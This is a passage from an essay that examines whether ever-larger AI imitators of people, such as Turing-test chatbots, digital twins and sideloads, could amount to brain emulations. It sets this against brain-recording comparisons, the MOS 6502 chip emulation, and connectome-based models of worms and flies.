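This reply seriously weakens any argument that rests only on the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. How much it helps depends on what Landauer's figure covers. Sandberg objects that such estimates count consciously learned facts and miss the information embodied in who we are, such as quirks, skills and ways of reaching a decision. The twin studies leave about a third of the variation to individual experience, chance and measurement error, and nobody knows how many bits that third represents. A diary also tends to repeat what its author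 finds interesting, so a gigabyte of diary isn't a gigabyte of new information about the author. (Branwen himself says that knowing someone's IQ and main personality traits is nowhere near enough to preserve their identity.)

The reply also requires a model of an average brain as a starting point. Branwen proposes to get one by mapping a brain in depth, but the training claim was supposed to make that work unnecessary. Someone would then have to know which synapses to change, and by how much, to match a particular person's genes and memories.

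Training a model on the pooled records of many people, as is already done with language models, teaches it what people generally do. It does not show which of the possible mechanisms they use, because a million counting boxes leave the same records as a million switch boxes. A defender of the training claim therefore could not get the average brain from pooled behaviour either, even though the records may contain enough bits. Fewer than five million people who each wrote 1,000 words a day for 60 years would together produce 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, before any allowance for overlap.

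Branwen's argument works much better for the behavioural standard. He suggests treating the brain as a black box and measuring its real complexity by the size of a smaller system that predicts its outputs. If the goal is only to match behaviour, adding a few hundred megabytes of data about a person to a model that already knows how people generally behave might produce an imitator that the person's friends would accept.

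### What more computation can do with a fixed record

Even when the record stays the same, more computation can help a model find patterns that a smaller one missed, such as a sore knee behind a slow walk upstairs, and averaging over many models can get more out of each page. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the gain was equivalent to about five times as much text. That is useful, but an ordinary writer's record falls short of the raw synapse count by a factor of millions and is about a twentieth the size of Branwen's estimate of the difference between people.

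Even an unlimited computer couldn't identify Rice's brain from his record alone. Suppose neuroscientists gave it a perfect general model of the human brain, with Rice's wiring filled in and only the strengths of his 10¹⁴ synapses missing. It tries every combination of strengths and rejects those that don't fit his record. Even if Rice had typed nonstop all his life, the record could determine at most 1.7 × 10¹⁰ of the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 0.003%. The computer would be left with an astronomical number of candidate brains. Many would differ only in details that don't matter to anyone. Others would give different answers about a childhood memory that Rice never mentioned, and more processing of the same record couldn't show which answer was his. Asking his brother or scanning his synapses might.

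## What imitators have gained from scale so far

Between 2012 and 2025, the computation used to train the largest AI models grew about a billion-fold, a thousand times the million-fold gain in the argument, so the claim about training is partly testable. If added computation turns imitators into emulations, recent models should already be hard to tell apart from the particular people they imitate, and their internal activity should be becoming more like a brain's.

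### Passing for a human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 284 students and online workers, who took turns as the judge and as the person compared with the machine. Each judge chatted with both at once for up to five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

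The two language models needed a persona to do this well. Jones and Bergen told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. A page of instructions doubled the model's win rate without any extra training.

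The games were also short, with a median of eight messages, and most judges made small talk. Judges did better when they said something bizarre or ordered the other side to ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

Later tests have given similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Group discussions seem slightly harder to fake. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people recognised the human discussion 61% of the time.

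Language models can clearly pass for human in a short chat, but this only requires seeming like some person. GPT-4.5 played a 19-year-old who didn't exist, so nobody could notice if it got him wrong. An imitation of a real person, such as Jerry Rice, has to satisfy people who know him.

### Passing for a particular person

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five imitators of one volunteer from ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Some were existing language models trained further on the messages, a method called fine-tuning. Others searched the archive for relevant passages before answering, and two combined both methods. For each of 60 questions, judges read the volunteer's real answer mixed in with the five imitations and ranked them by how likely each was to be genuine.

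Five strangers, who had seen only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one imitator's answers to the volunteer's own. Seven friends and acquaintances, judging the same imitators with more knowledge of the volunteer, chose the real answers more often than any imitator's. The study was limited to one volunteer, twelve judges and a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Once the messages covered about eight years, adding older ones no longer increased the overlap in wording with the volunteer's real replies.

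A larger model did better in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the study's lead author. The system could search 434,085 messages he had sent or received, and it had his personality-test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends chatted for up to ten minutes with two anonymous partners and guessed which one was him.

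In ten games, the judges chose between the system and another friend pretending to be the man it imitated, and they chose the system seven times. In twenty games, the system faced the man himself, and they chose the system in seven. With so few games, neither result can be distinguished from chance.

The game was hard for the judges even when all the players were human. In a separate run of 30 such games among groups of friends, judges identified the right friend 17 times. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbade unrelated personal questions. This kept the game from being trivial, but it also ruled out questions about shared memories, which would be the most likely to expose an imitator.

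Some friends noticed faults anyway. The system overdid his style, with too many emojis and the same opening phrase three times in one chat. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back, though he would have. When the real man mentioned New Orleans, his friend recognised the place where they had held a bachelor party, but the system didn't pick up the reference. The instructions told the model to stay on topic, which may explain some of these faults. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also old by now, and a current model might well win more games.

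### Predicting what a person will answer

Surveys allow a more precise test on many more people. In this research, a "digital twin" is a language model that is given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their lives and opinions for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

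The team first built its twins with GPT-4o and has since rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. The table shows results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions. For each question they scored, Park and colleagues withheld the person's answer from the twin.

| Who or what answers | Same answer as the person |
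|---|---|
| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A model with 27 billion parameters, given both and fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twin comes within five points of the person's own consistency. Guessing the most common answer gets three-quarters of the way to that benchmark, and the twin closes about four-fifths of the remaining gap. The best result without fine-tuning closes about two-thirds of it. Some of that gain is retrieval, since the interviews directly state the answer to about one in ten scored questions.

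For the training claim, the important comparison is between the two generations of model. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about 4 points on average, while adding the interview and survey answers was worth 12 points. The newer model's advantage was also nearly the same whether it had a full portrait of someone or only a few demographic facts. That suggests that it became better at answering survey questions in general and no better at using what made each person different. Once Park and colleagues corrected for random variation between runs, the two models were indistinguishable on this survey. (The comparison isn't a clean test of scale, because the team changed the prompts as well as the model.)

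The newer model was worse in some respects. Interview-based twins built with GPT-4o exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 3.3, and those built with Opus 5.5 by 5.2. The Opus 5.5 twins' answers also varied less from person to person than the real people's answers did.

Neither generation predicted well how people would behave with money at stake. In five economic games, which tested traits such as generosity and trust, the full portrait of a person predicted choices no better than demographic facts did, or than assuming everyone makes the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act on those values when they have something to lose.

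Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 more studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Some studies used well-known experiments, whose results may have been in the language model's training text, but others were newly designed.

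Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. On average, the twins' answers were hardly closer to people's than those the model produced from only 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1, their original model.

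The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes and circumstances close to those in the interviews and surveys, while Peng and colleagues covered a much wider range of situations, some of them new. A brain emulation should be able to handle the new situations too.

One fault that Peng and colleagues found may even get worse with scale. Their twins tended to answer factual questions, such as ones about fees and surcharges, correctly when the real people didn't, and they also made more rational choices than those people. Training a larger model on more text usually makes it more knowledgeable, but an accurate imitation of an ordinary person has to reproduce the gaps in that person's knowledge.

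### Sideloads

Some people try to preserve individuals by building imitators of them. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to make a "sideload", a model of a person that consists mainly of a very long prompt for a language model. The subject lists the facts that best predict their everyday behaviour and adds memories, samples of their writing and a record of their thoughts. They then talk to the sideload and correct it until it seems right.

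Alexey Turchin made an imitation of himself, called a sideload, in about a month. He estimated that it got 70% of the facts about him right and captured 20% of his style, and that its ability to produce original ideas like his was "near zero". He was judging a sideload of himself made with 2024 models, and larger models can now read much longer prompts. Turchin and Sitelew expect different ways of copying a mind to converge, in theory, on a model that *behaves* similarly. They list missing "neural-level information" among a sideload's drawbacks and say that a sideload isn't an upload.

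A more elaborate sideload appeared in 2026. Friends of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher who died in 2022, built it from about 4,000 pages of his messages, his scientific papers and memories supplied by his mother, who agreed to the project. More than 25 small programs prepare each reply by looking up memories, choosing a mood and planning what to say. One language model then drafts the text and another edits it.

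A close friend wrote that the model conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately. Others reacted badly, mostly because of their beliefs about consciousness or religion. The makers report that the model often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished dissertation. They also report that someone has to correct its errors by hand every day. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so they had little record of his private thoughts.

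The model's construction shows how differently an imitator can work from the person it imitates. The model sometimes complains of aches and other bodily sensations, as Kiriluk might have. The software picks these complaints at random from a list, and a counter keeps it from repeating one too soon. A faster computer could shorten the three to five minutes each reply takes, but the software would still pick the complaints from a list.

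### Whether larger models work more like brains

In the studies of individuals, people judged only what the imitators wrote. To find out whether scale also makes a model more brain-like inside, researchers need to compare its internal activity with recordings from a brain. Vision suits this comparison because an experimenter can show the same pictures to an animal and a model.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested more than 600 models. The ventral stream is the series of brain areas that primates, including humans, use to recognise objects. Each model was trained to name the objects in photographs, without any brain data. Gokce and Schrimpf varied the models' size, design and number of training pictures, then gave each model two scores.

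The score for behaviour measures whether a model confuses the same objects that primates confuse. The score for the brain compares the model with recordings from 461 neurons and electrode sites in four visual areas. For each site, a standard statistical method uses 90% of the pictures to fit a weighted sum of the model's internal values that predicts how strongly the site responds. The score depends on how well that sum predicts the responses to the other 10%. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

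More computation raised both scores at first. Then the brain score levelled off while the behaviour score kept rising. The fitted curves are

behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

brain = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

where C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. For a model trained with 10²¹ operations, the formulas give 0.54 for behaviour and 0.45 for the brain. With a million times more computation, behaviour reaches 0.80 and the brain score 0.48. The behaviour figure is a long extrapolation from a rounded exponent, so it could easily be off by several hundredths. The brain score can't pass 0.48 on this curve, however much computation a developer adds.

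This is close to a direct test of the training claim on a small part of what a brain does, and the result goes against the claim. As these models got better at imitating behaviour, their match to the brain eventually stopped improving.

The levelling-off also appears in newer data. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, repeated the analysis on eight sets of recordings, some from electrodes in monkeys and others from human brain scans and sensors outside the head. In all eight, more training computation improved the models' match to the recordings, but the gains tailed off.

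The plateau isn't a fixed limit on artificial networks, though. Gokce and colleagues attribute it to the training signal, because learning to recognise ordinary photographs makes a network process them only somewhat as a brain does. Fine-tuning on brain recordings raised the scores slightly further. The height of the plateau also depends on the recordings and on how much brain data researchers use to set the weights, so a score of 0.48 doesn't mean that the models contain 48% of a visual system.

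Researchers disagree about whether behaviour keeps improving with scale. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) argued that as vision models became more accurate, they relied on visual strategies less like those of humans and became worse at predicting activity in a higher visual area. Neither side found that scale leads to a brain-like mechanism.

### Language models and Centaur

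The evidence for language is more favourable to scale. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth reported in 2023 that larger language models were better at predicting the brain activity of three people who listened to stories in a scanner. Going from 125 million parameters to 30 billion improved the predictions by about 15%. The improvement followed the logarithm of model size, so another gain of that size would take another 240-fold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, a million-fold increase would add about 38%, but in some brain areas the predictions were already approaching the highest score that noisy scans allow.

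AlKhamissi and colleagues found contrary evidence in a 2025 study, *From Language to Cognition*. They followed language models of eight sizes through training and compared them with activity in the brain's language areas. The match improved mainly while the models were learning the rules of language, and much less as they went on to acquire knowledge and reasoning skills. A bigger model gives the statistical fit more internal values to combine in a weighted sum, which makes a good match easier to find. Once the team controlled for this, size did not reliably predict the match.

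The strongest evidence for the training claim may be Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did, and better than nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also predicted choices well in some new tasks and in familiar tasks set in a new story.

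Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of people making decisions and reading sentences. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although the fine-tuning had used only behaviour. So training on human choices can, at least sometimes, move a model's internal activity closer to what a scanner records. This supports the training claim, but the improvement came from a special collection of data rather than a larger model.

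Critics have questioned whether Centaur gets its answers in a human way. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory, and it recalled 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same response. Someone who understood the order would have obeyed it, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the records that didn't depend on understanding the task.

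Centaur was built to predict choices in experiments like those in its training data, and it does this very well. The digit test lies outside that range, which is a fair defence of Centaur as a predictor, but an emulation has to keep behaving like a person when the task changes. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT. They caution that the older Llama model underlying Centaur, or the way they formatted the questions, might explain this.

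### What a match to brain recordings leaves out

Even a much better match would be weak evidence of emulation. Anyone can predict the reading of a thermometer in York fairly well from the reading of one in Leeds, because the same weather reaches both cities. This works even if one thermometer is a glass tube of alcohol and the other an electronic sensor. In the vision experiments, the brain and the model receive the same photograph, and both have to extract roughly the same information from it to recognise the object. A weighted sum of the model's values can therefore predict a neuron's response even if the brain and the model process the photograph differently.

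Gokce and colleagues compared networks with quite different designs, including some with feedback connections loosely inspired by the brain and others that process the whole picture at once, a method borrowed from language models. With little training, the designs differed widely in how well they matched the brain, but with enough training they converged on similar scores. If such different mechanisms can match a brain about equally well, we can't tell from the score which of them the brain uses, if any.

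All these comparisons are also correlational, and Gokce and colleagues say that better prediction of recordings doesn't establish a shared mechanism. A perturbation experiment would be more informative. If silencing certain neurons stops a monkey from recognising faces, silencing the corresponding parts of an emulation should have the same effect. A typical vision model often has no corresponding part to silence, because one neuron's counterpart is a weighted sum of thousands of values.

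The recordings also cover very little of the brain. A vision model with a perfect score in the 2024 study would predict the responses of 461 sites to fewer than 3,000 still images. It would have nothing corresponding to the millions of neurons around those sites or the synapses that connect them, and it would contain none of the recorded animal's memories.

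## Why a brain map and a fast computer do not yet make a working brain model

If imitating behaviour doesn't produce an emulation, researchers can try to build one directly, by measuring a brain and programming a model from the measurements. Engineers have emulated a computer chip this way, and they succeeded because they knew things about chips that nobody yet knows about brains.

### A chip rebuilt from photographs

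The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple II and, with small changes, in the Atari 2600 and the Nintendo Entertainment System. Engineers laid it out by hand in the 1970s, and the original drawing later went missing. Archaeology Magazine describes how Greg James, a graphics programmer, recovered the design from the chip itself. He dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the metal wiring, then stripped it away and photographed each layer below, down to the bare silicon. He then traced every wire and component in the enlarged pictures.

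The team used simple rules about how the layers overlap to turn these tracings into a list of components, including 3,510 transistors, and their connections. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, report only 8 errors in more than 20,000 components, all of which they corrected. Cox (2011) points out in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that, besides this list, the team needed little more than a fairly generic transistor simulator. After they had scanned the Atari's television chip in the same way, the two simulated chips ran Atari games together.

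The result is an emulation at the level of transistors, and nobody had to study the games to build it.

Photographs were enough because engineers already knew how a transistor behaves. In a chip like the 6502, each transistor is a switch that opens or closes depending on the voltage at one of its terminals. All the transistors follow this same rule, so once the team knew where they were and how they were connected, it had almost nothing left to measure.

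In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the simulated chip to test the methods of neuroscience. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Then they removed one transistor at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study an animal with damage to one part of its brain, and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only some of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake a few of these for *Donkey Kong* transistors, when they actually belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that one game needs and another doesn't.

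Jonas and Kording could observe every wire in the chip at every moment, yet they conclude that even unlimited data may not be enough to understand how a brain processes information. This is a serious warning for neuroscience but a weaker objection to brain emulation. Their copy of the chip worked perfectly before they analysed it, so someone who knows the parts and the wiring can build a working copy without understanding the overall design. Brains are difficult to copy because of their parts. Neurons are partly random and vastly more complex than transistors, as Jonas and Kording note, and the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

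### The steps from a brain to a model

To rebuild a brain as James and the Silvermans rebuilt the chip, researchers would have to do five things:

1. Choose a level of detail, such as point neurons or neurons divided into compartments, and decide what to leave out.
2. Map the wiring, to find out which neurons connect to which.
3. Set the behaviour of every neuron and synapse. The model needs to know how easily each neuron fires, whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strongly, and for how long.
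4. Add chemical signals that travel outside the wiring, and the rules by which synapses change as the animal learns.
5. Test the model against a living brain, ideally in situations that nobody used to build it.

The chip's designers had in effect settled step 1 decades earlier by making sure that all that mattered about a transistor was whether it was on or off. Step 3 took one rule, and step 4 wasn't needed.

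Step 3 alone is an enormous task for a brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. At 100 per neuron, a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would have 8.6 trillion parameters. An electron microscope shows few of the molecules that determine their values.

Researchers also can't complete the steps strictly in order, because nobody knows in advance which details matter. They have to choose a level of detail, build a model and see whether it fails. If it fails, the cause may be a missing connection, a wrong parameter, an ignored chemical or too coarse a level of detail, and researchers often can't tell which from the failure alone.

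Skipping the choice in step 1 makes it easy to claim too much. In 2009 IBM researchers announced a brain simulation that the press called "cat-scale". An article on The New Atlantis website objected that the researchers had left out many details of neurons without explaining whether they mattered. It added that the researchers could have simplified the neurons further, fitted more of them on the same computer, and called the result "ape-scale" or "human-scale".

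### The worm *C. elegans*

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons, is the best test of whether a map and a computer are enough. Computing power never limited a simple model of it. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The fastest supercomputers have become more than a million times faster since 1997, so worm researchers have already had the million-fold gain that the argument requires.

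They have also had a map for forty years. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the team traced neurons through printed electron micrographs with coloured pens, after the computer they had hoped to use, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate. The project took 15 years and combined pieces of five worms.

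Researchers have since made about ten more maps, each from a single worm, and found that worms differ more than the first map suggested. In two genetically identical worms of the same age, nearly the same neurons touch one another, but as many as 40% to 50% of the synapses at those contacts can differ. A model that takes its wiring from one worm and its activity from another may therefore pair activity with wiring that didn't produce it.

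Recordings of the worm's activity are much less complete than its maps. Researchers engineer neurons to glow when active, a method called calcium imaging, and film them through a microscope. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons at once. One large study filmed about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, taking 1.7 images a second. The recordings total about 1,000 minutes, roughly a twentieth of one worm's two-week life. Movement is the main obstacle, Schons explains, because a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into loops that tracking software can't follow.

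Direct electrical measurements are even scarcer because a researcher has to open up an immobilised worm and record from one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that has been building a digital worm since 2011, had to estimate the behaviour of many of the worm's ion channels from related channels in other animals.

### Signals that the worm's map did not predict

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how well the worm's map predicts the way signals travel. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a laser and glow when active, then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the rest of the head for a response. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed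 the activity of the other.

They compared these measurements with a model built from the wiring diagram. The model took the strength of each connection from the anatomy, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes that the neurons express, and the remaining values from common assumptions. The model got some things right. Pairs of neurons for which it predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly, and directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart.

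Overall the agreement was poor. R², a standard measure of fit, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average response. The model's R² was below 0. The team then let software choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

This is partly because neurons also communicate without synapses. They release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing these chemicals. In 53 pairs of neurons, the signal they had found in ordinary worms was absent in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate entirely outside the wiring. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong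 responses in three types of neuron that, according to the map, should hardly have reacted.

Even the apparent sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, can be misleading. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide.

The study has limits. The worms were held still, and the genetic changes had made them sluggish. Drifting chemicals may also matter more in a tiny animal than in a large brain, where they have further to travel. Finally, the model's assumptions about timing could be wrong, which would make the map look worse than it is. But wrong assumptions would be another example of the modelling problem, because the team had to assume values that nobody had measured.

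The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025 included any of these.

### What worm models can do

BAAIWorm (2024) is the most advanced model in that review. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The body moves through simulated fluid, and what it encounters there feeds back to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does.

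Its builders checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against direct recordings and assigned values to the others according to their function. For the synapses, they used software to search for settings that reproduced the correlations between neurons in calcium recordings. The average squared error was 0.076, so the model's correlations typically differed from the recorded ones by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a much closer match would not have shown that the synapse settings were right, because the software chose them to reproduce those correlations.

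A harder test is to stimulate the model's neurons one at a time and compare the responses with those of living worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) makes this comparison for a small set of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. No model yet covers all of the worm's behaviors, which include sleeping, finding a mate, and learning to avoid a smell it associates with harm.

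Another approach avoids the wiring altogether. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks could predict about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or 14 seconds. To estimate how much data a longer forecast would need, Zanichelli and colleagues use the finding that doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. Going from 20 steps to 180 is a nine-fold improvement. If that takes a nine-fold reduction in error, the number of doublings is

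log 9 / log 1.57 ≈ 4.9

which is about 30 times as much data, or recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That would buy about two minutes of prediction, for neural activity without any model of what the worm senses or does. The networks would also still be imitators, in this case of brain activity, because nothing in their design corresponds to the worm's synapses.

Schons warns against using the worm to dismiss brain emulation in general, since a small animal can be harder to record than a larger one. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, and it seems to rely unusually heavily on signals that travel outside the wiring. These are fair points about how soon other animals might be emulated, but they don't support the argument from faster hardware, because none of these difficulties comes from a lack of computing power.

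### How different settings produce the same recording

More recordings of the same kind may not solve the problem, even if researchers can afford them. Suppose that neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and that C's activity is

C = a × A + b × B

where a and b are the strengths of the two connections. A negative strength means that the connection inhibits C. Suppose also that a single sensory neuron drives both A and B, so that they are always equally active. Whenever both are at 10, the recording shows C at 20, and whenever both are at 20, it shows C at 40. Any strengths that add up to 2 fit this perfectly:

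| a | b | C when A and B are both 10 | C when A and B are both 20 | C when A is 10 and B is silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

A thousand more hours of recording wouldn't help, because A and B would still rise and fall together. A faster computer could list more settings that fit the recordings, but it couldn't determine which is correct. A wiring diagram would help somewhat. It would confirm that both connections exist, and synapse size might suggest which is stronger, but the diagram might not reveal that B inhibits C.

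The last column shows what a perturbation experiment adds. If an experimenter silences B while A stays at 10, the four settings predict four different results, so one measurement is enough to identify the right setting. A modeller who skipped the experiment and guessed wrong might not notice until something changed the activity of only A or only B, such as an injury or an unfamiliar smell.

The advantage of perturbation carries over to real worms, even though a worm has thousands of connections and its neurons don't simply add up their inputs. Randi and colleagues used the responses they had measured to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. These predictions were better than any they could make from the wiring.

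Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to extend this approach to the worm's entire nervous system, by activating and silencing neurons to learn how each one turns its inputs into outputs. They expect to need thousands of hours of experiments, which is plausible. At one stimulus every 30 seconds, activating each of 300 neurons once takes two and a half hours. But two neurons can have an effect together that neither has alone, and testing all 44,850 pairs would take 374 hours. Testing all 4.5 million groups of three would take more than four years. Experimenters would also have to repeat each trial, including in worms that are hungry, full or asleep. Laboratories can work in parallel and could use a good model to choose which combinations to test, so the full count is an upper limit.

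The misleading results from the Atari chip don't count against this use of perturbation. Jonas and Kording's imaginary researcher went wrong by deciding what a transistor was for. Someone fitting a model only needs to record what changed and reject any settings that predict a different change.

### What wiring predicted in flies

Two fruit fly studies published in 2024 are strong evidence that a connectome can be useful even without measurements of every neuron, although the worm results might suggest otherwise.

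One is the model by Shiu and colleagues that Eon Systems later connected to a virtual body. It uses the same electrical constants for every neuron. The strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neuron's main transmitter, which software infers from microscope images. The only number left to adjust sets the strength of all synapses. The model still correctly predicted most of the team's results on feeding and grooming, and shuffling the connection strengths ruined its response to sugar. For these circuits, at least, the wiring contains much of the information a modeller needs.

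The fly model's success is narrower than it looks beside the worm's failure. Many of the fly tests checked only whether a neuron or muscle would respond, while Randi and colleagues also compared the size of the responses, which is harder to predict. The feeding and grooming circuits also run fairly directly from the senses to the muscles. And because the rest of the model brain is silent until something stimulates it, the predictions did not have to account for whatever else a living fly's brain is doing.

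The other study, by Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using 64 types of neuron and their measured connections. Neurons of the same type shared the same settings, which left fewer than a thousand missing values for tens of thousands of neurons. To set these values, the team held the wiring fixed and trained the network to detect motion in videos, without fitting it to recordings of neural activity. The responses of the model's neurons matched measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to light, to dark, and to movement in a particular direction.

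The result is remarkable because computation supplied values that nobody had measured. The method worked because the wiring and the task together constrained those values much more than either would alone. The team also found that the method works better when each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, as neurons in real brains do.

The method left some ambiguity. The team trained 50 versions of the network from different starting values, and they didn't all reach the same solution, although the versions that detected motion best tended to match the real neurons best. The method also requires researchers to know what a circuit does. Decades of experiments had established that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but nobody could write down a comparable task for the neurons that hold Jerry Rice's memories of his childhood. The settings of those neurons also came from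 his own life, so other people's neurons of the same type would not share them.

Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, could arrive within the decade. They still name experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### Schulman's objection

The writer Ari Schulman doubts that a shortage of data is the only obstacle. *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (Schulman, 2009) argues that people can copy a computer one layer at a time because engineers designed the layers to be separate. Nobody designed the brain, and Schulman sees no sign that its layers separate so neatly, since chemistry changes thoughts and experience changes the brain's structure.

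A neuron may therefore not be a "black box", a part that other parts affect only through its inputs and outputs. Even if it is, no designer can supply its specification, so researchers have to infer it from observation and can never be completely confident in it. Schulman asks how accurate a copy would have to be. A processor that ran a million instructions a second with 99.9% accuracy would make a thousand mistakes every second, and its program would soon crash.

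The philosopher and cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons, one by one, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. He found it absurd that the person would keep talking normally but gradually stop meaning anything. Schulman agrees if neurons are black boxes, but writes that if they aren't, the replacement would slowly kill the person.

The usual reply is that brains tolerate errors far better than processors do. A physicist made this point in the comments under Schulman's later article for The New Atlantis. He argued that neurons are so noisy that exact biological accuracy can't matter, and that a powerful enough computer can simulate any system that obeys the laws of physics. Schulman answered that nobody knows which details are noise, and that small errors in the basic parts might add up to large differences in behaviour.

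Random errors in a brain model do less damage than systematic errors of the same size. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses of equal strength, and a model gets each one wrong by about 10%, at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the combined input is off by about 0.1% (10% divided by the square root of 10,000). If the model instead makes every synapse 10% too strong, the input is off by the full 10%. A brain's tolerance of noise is therefore a good reason not to demand a perfect model, but it doesn't protect against a systematic mistake, such as leaving out a chemical that affects all the synapses of one type.

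Another reply, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that if neurons turn out to be the wrong level to simulate, simulating a lower level will delay the project by only a decade or two. That could be about right for computing speed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that adding chemistry to a model with detailed electrical compartments multiplies the computation a thousand-fold. A thousand-fold gain in speed takes ten doublings. Kurzweil also expects scanning to improve in time, but this is much less certain because the lower level adds a vast number of new values to measure in a living or preserved brain.

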